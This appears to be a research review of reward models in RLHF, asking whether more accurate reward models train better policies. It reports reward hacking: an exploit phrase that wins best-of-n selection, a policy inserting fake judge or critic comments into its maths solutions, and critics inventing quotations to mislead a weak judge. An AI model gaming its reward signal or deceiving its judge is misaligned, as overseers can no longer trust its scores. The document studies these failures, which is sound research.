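An invented example shows how rare these places can be. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and the reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one, with one exception. One answer in 1,000 is wrong but contains the phrase "as the official solution confirms", and the reward model scores these answers above all others. On pairs of one right and one wrong answer, this reward model is 99.8% accurate. The table shows the results of using it to pick the best of many answers.

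| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 93% |
| 16 | 98% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | Under 0.1% |

A larger sample helps at first because it is more likely to contain a correct answer, but it eventually hurts because it is also more likely to contain the phrase. Reinforcement learning can lead to the same result without sampling thousands of answers to any one question. Once the phrase receives a high reward on a few questions, training makes it more common in answers to all of them.

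Real reward models can go wrong with much smaller samples. Frick and colleagues had reward models choose among up to 32 answers, and on the MBPP-Plus programming tasks many of the models picked worse programs as the number of choices grew.

More oracle labels help only if the training pairs include the exploit, and rare exploits are often missing. If only one answer in a million contained the phrase, a set of 10,000 pairs would have a 2% chance of including it, but a policy could still find it during a long training run.

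Christiano and colleagues saw a related failure with oracle labels in one test, when they collected all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout it, as they normally did. The reward model learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally indefinitely.

An experimenter with an answer key can reduce the problem by regularly labelling the policy's newest answers and retraining the reward model. If the key covers every training question, she can also drop the reward model and reward the policy for matching the key. That run is a better reference for comparing policies than one trained with an oracle-labelled reward model, because it avoids the reward model's errors.

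### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) concluded that a reward model can be too accurate. They trained small, medium and large T5 language models to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They used separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and varied how long each one trained. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies on all three qualities. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate ones caused overfitting.

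This is weak evidence about a reward model trained on oracle labels, because the most accurate reward models in the study were right only 69% of the time on relevance, 70% on completeness and 77% on factuality. Three other reward models, with accuracies between 70% and 78%, evaluated the finished policies, so a policy may have scored well by exploiting errors in those models.

The way Chen and colleagues varied accuracy is a further problem because longer training can also increase the scale of a reward model's scores, as explained earlier, and larger scores can push a policy further from its starting point. The difference between policies may therefore come from scale. Chance could also produce the pattern. If 20 reward models all trained equally good policies, the most accurate one would rank first by chance only one time in 20. Repeated runs with the best few reward models would be a stronger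 test.

As Enduro shows, a reward can be perfectly accurate about success and still give an untrained agent nothing to learn from.

Frick and colleagues ran a more direct test while validating PPE. They used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model's top-ranked answer became the chosen answer, and a lower-ranked one became the rejected answer. Training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to preference pairs without reinforcement learning. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

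| Reward model | Accuracy on right-versus-wrong pairs | Rating of the policy it trained |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 61% | 1172 |

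The most accurate reward model produced the best policy, but lower in the table, accuracy predicted policy quality poorly. Although InternLM2-20B was more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter version, its policy was rated 31 points lower. Four policies were rated no higher than the untrained model's 1178. Across the table's nine rows, the correlation between accuracy and rating is about 0.6.

Accuracy on a separate set of human votes best predicted the ratings. The correlation reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave most weight to the prompt categories where a reward model did worst. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category, so a high average does little to prevent exploitation. An experimenter should therefore report the oracle run's accuracy in its worst subject as well as overall.

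Nine reward models are too few to show that human votes are the better predictor. The rough 95% intervals are −0.1 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.80. The comparison also favours human votes, because human votes determined the policies' ratings. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for style, the measures based on human votes predicted them slightly less well, while those based on correctness did as well as before. Grading the policies' answers against an answer key might have favoured the measures based on correctness.

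The results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. DPO trained the policy on answers written beforehand, so the policy had little chance to find new exploits. Frick and colleagues note that other training methods may need different qualities in a reward model.

### Training with a judge, a debate or an answer key

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) compared realistic sources of reward with an answer key. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems. In the simplest version, a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of verdicts that favoured the solution.

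In the debate version, a critic first wrote a short argument against the solution, and the judge read both. The critic's reward was the share of verdicts against the solution. One policy learned both roles, so the critic improved along with the solver. A third version used no judge and rewarded any final answer that matched the answer key.

| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
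| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The answer key produced the best policy here, and debate recovered 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the key. The larger difference came later in training, when the policy trained with the judge alone kept gaining reward while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic, which appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

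With a critic, the judge continued to distinguish right answers from wrong ones well for much longer, and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop training then. Comparing only peak accuracy would understate what debate added, so experimenters who test policies against a ceiling should also compare them at the end of training.

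The improvement depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The limit prevented this, but it also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the policy became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. They point out that the policy could already solve most of the problems at the start, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the policy by restricting its reasoning.

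Longer debates helped more when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Adding a critic then helped, and letting the solver answer the critic helped further. With both, the policy was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and one critic. The arguments were often poor. With the weak judge, critics invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem.

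The policy learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions than when it assessed one at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. An AI judge that labels preference pairs could have the same weakness, even if its labels look accurate before the policy starts adapting to them.

The policy trained on the answer key earned noticeably more reward on its training problems than on new ones, and this gap was much larger than for the policies trained with a judge. Kenton and colleagues don't know why.

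Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics, where they could check the results against an answer key. They expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on subjective questions. Those questions have no answer key, so no oracle run could measure how far a policy had fallen short.
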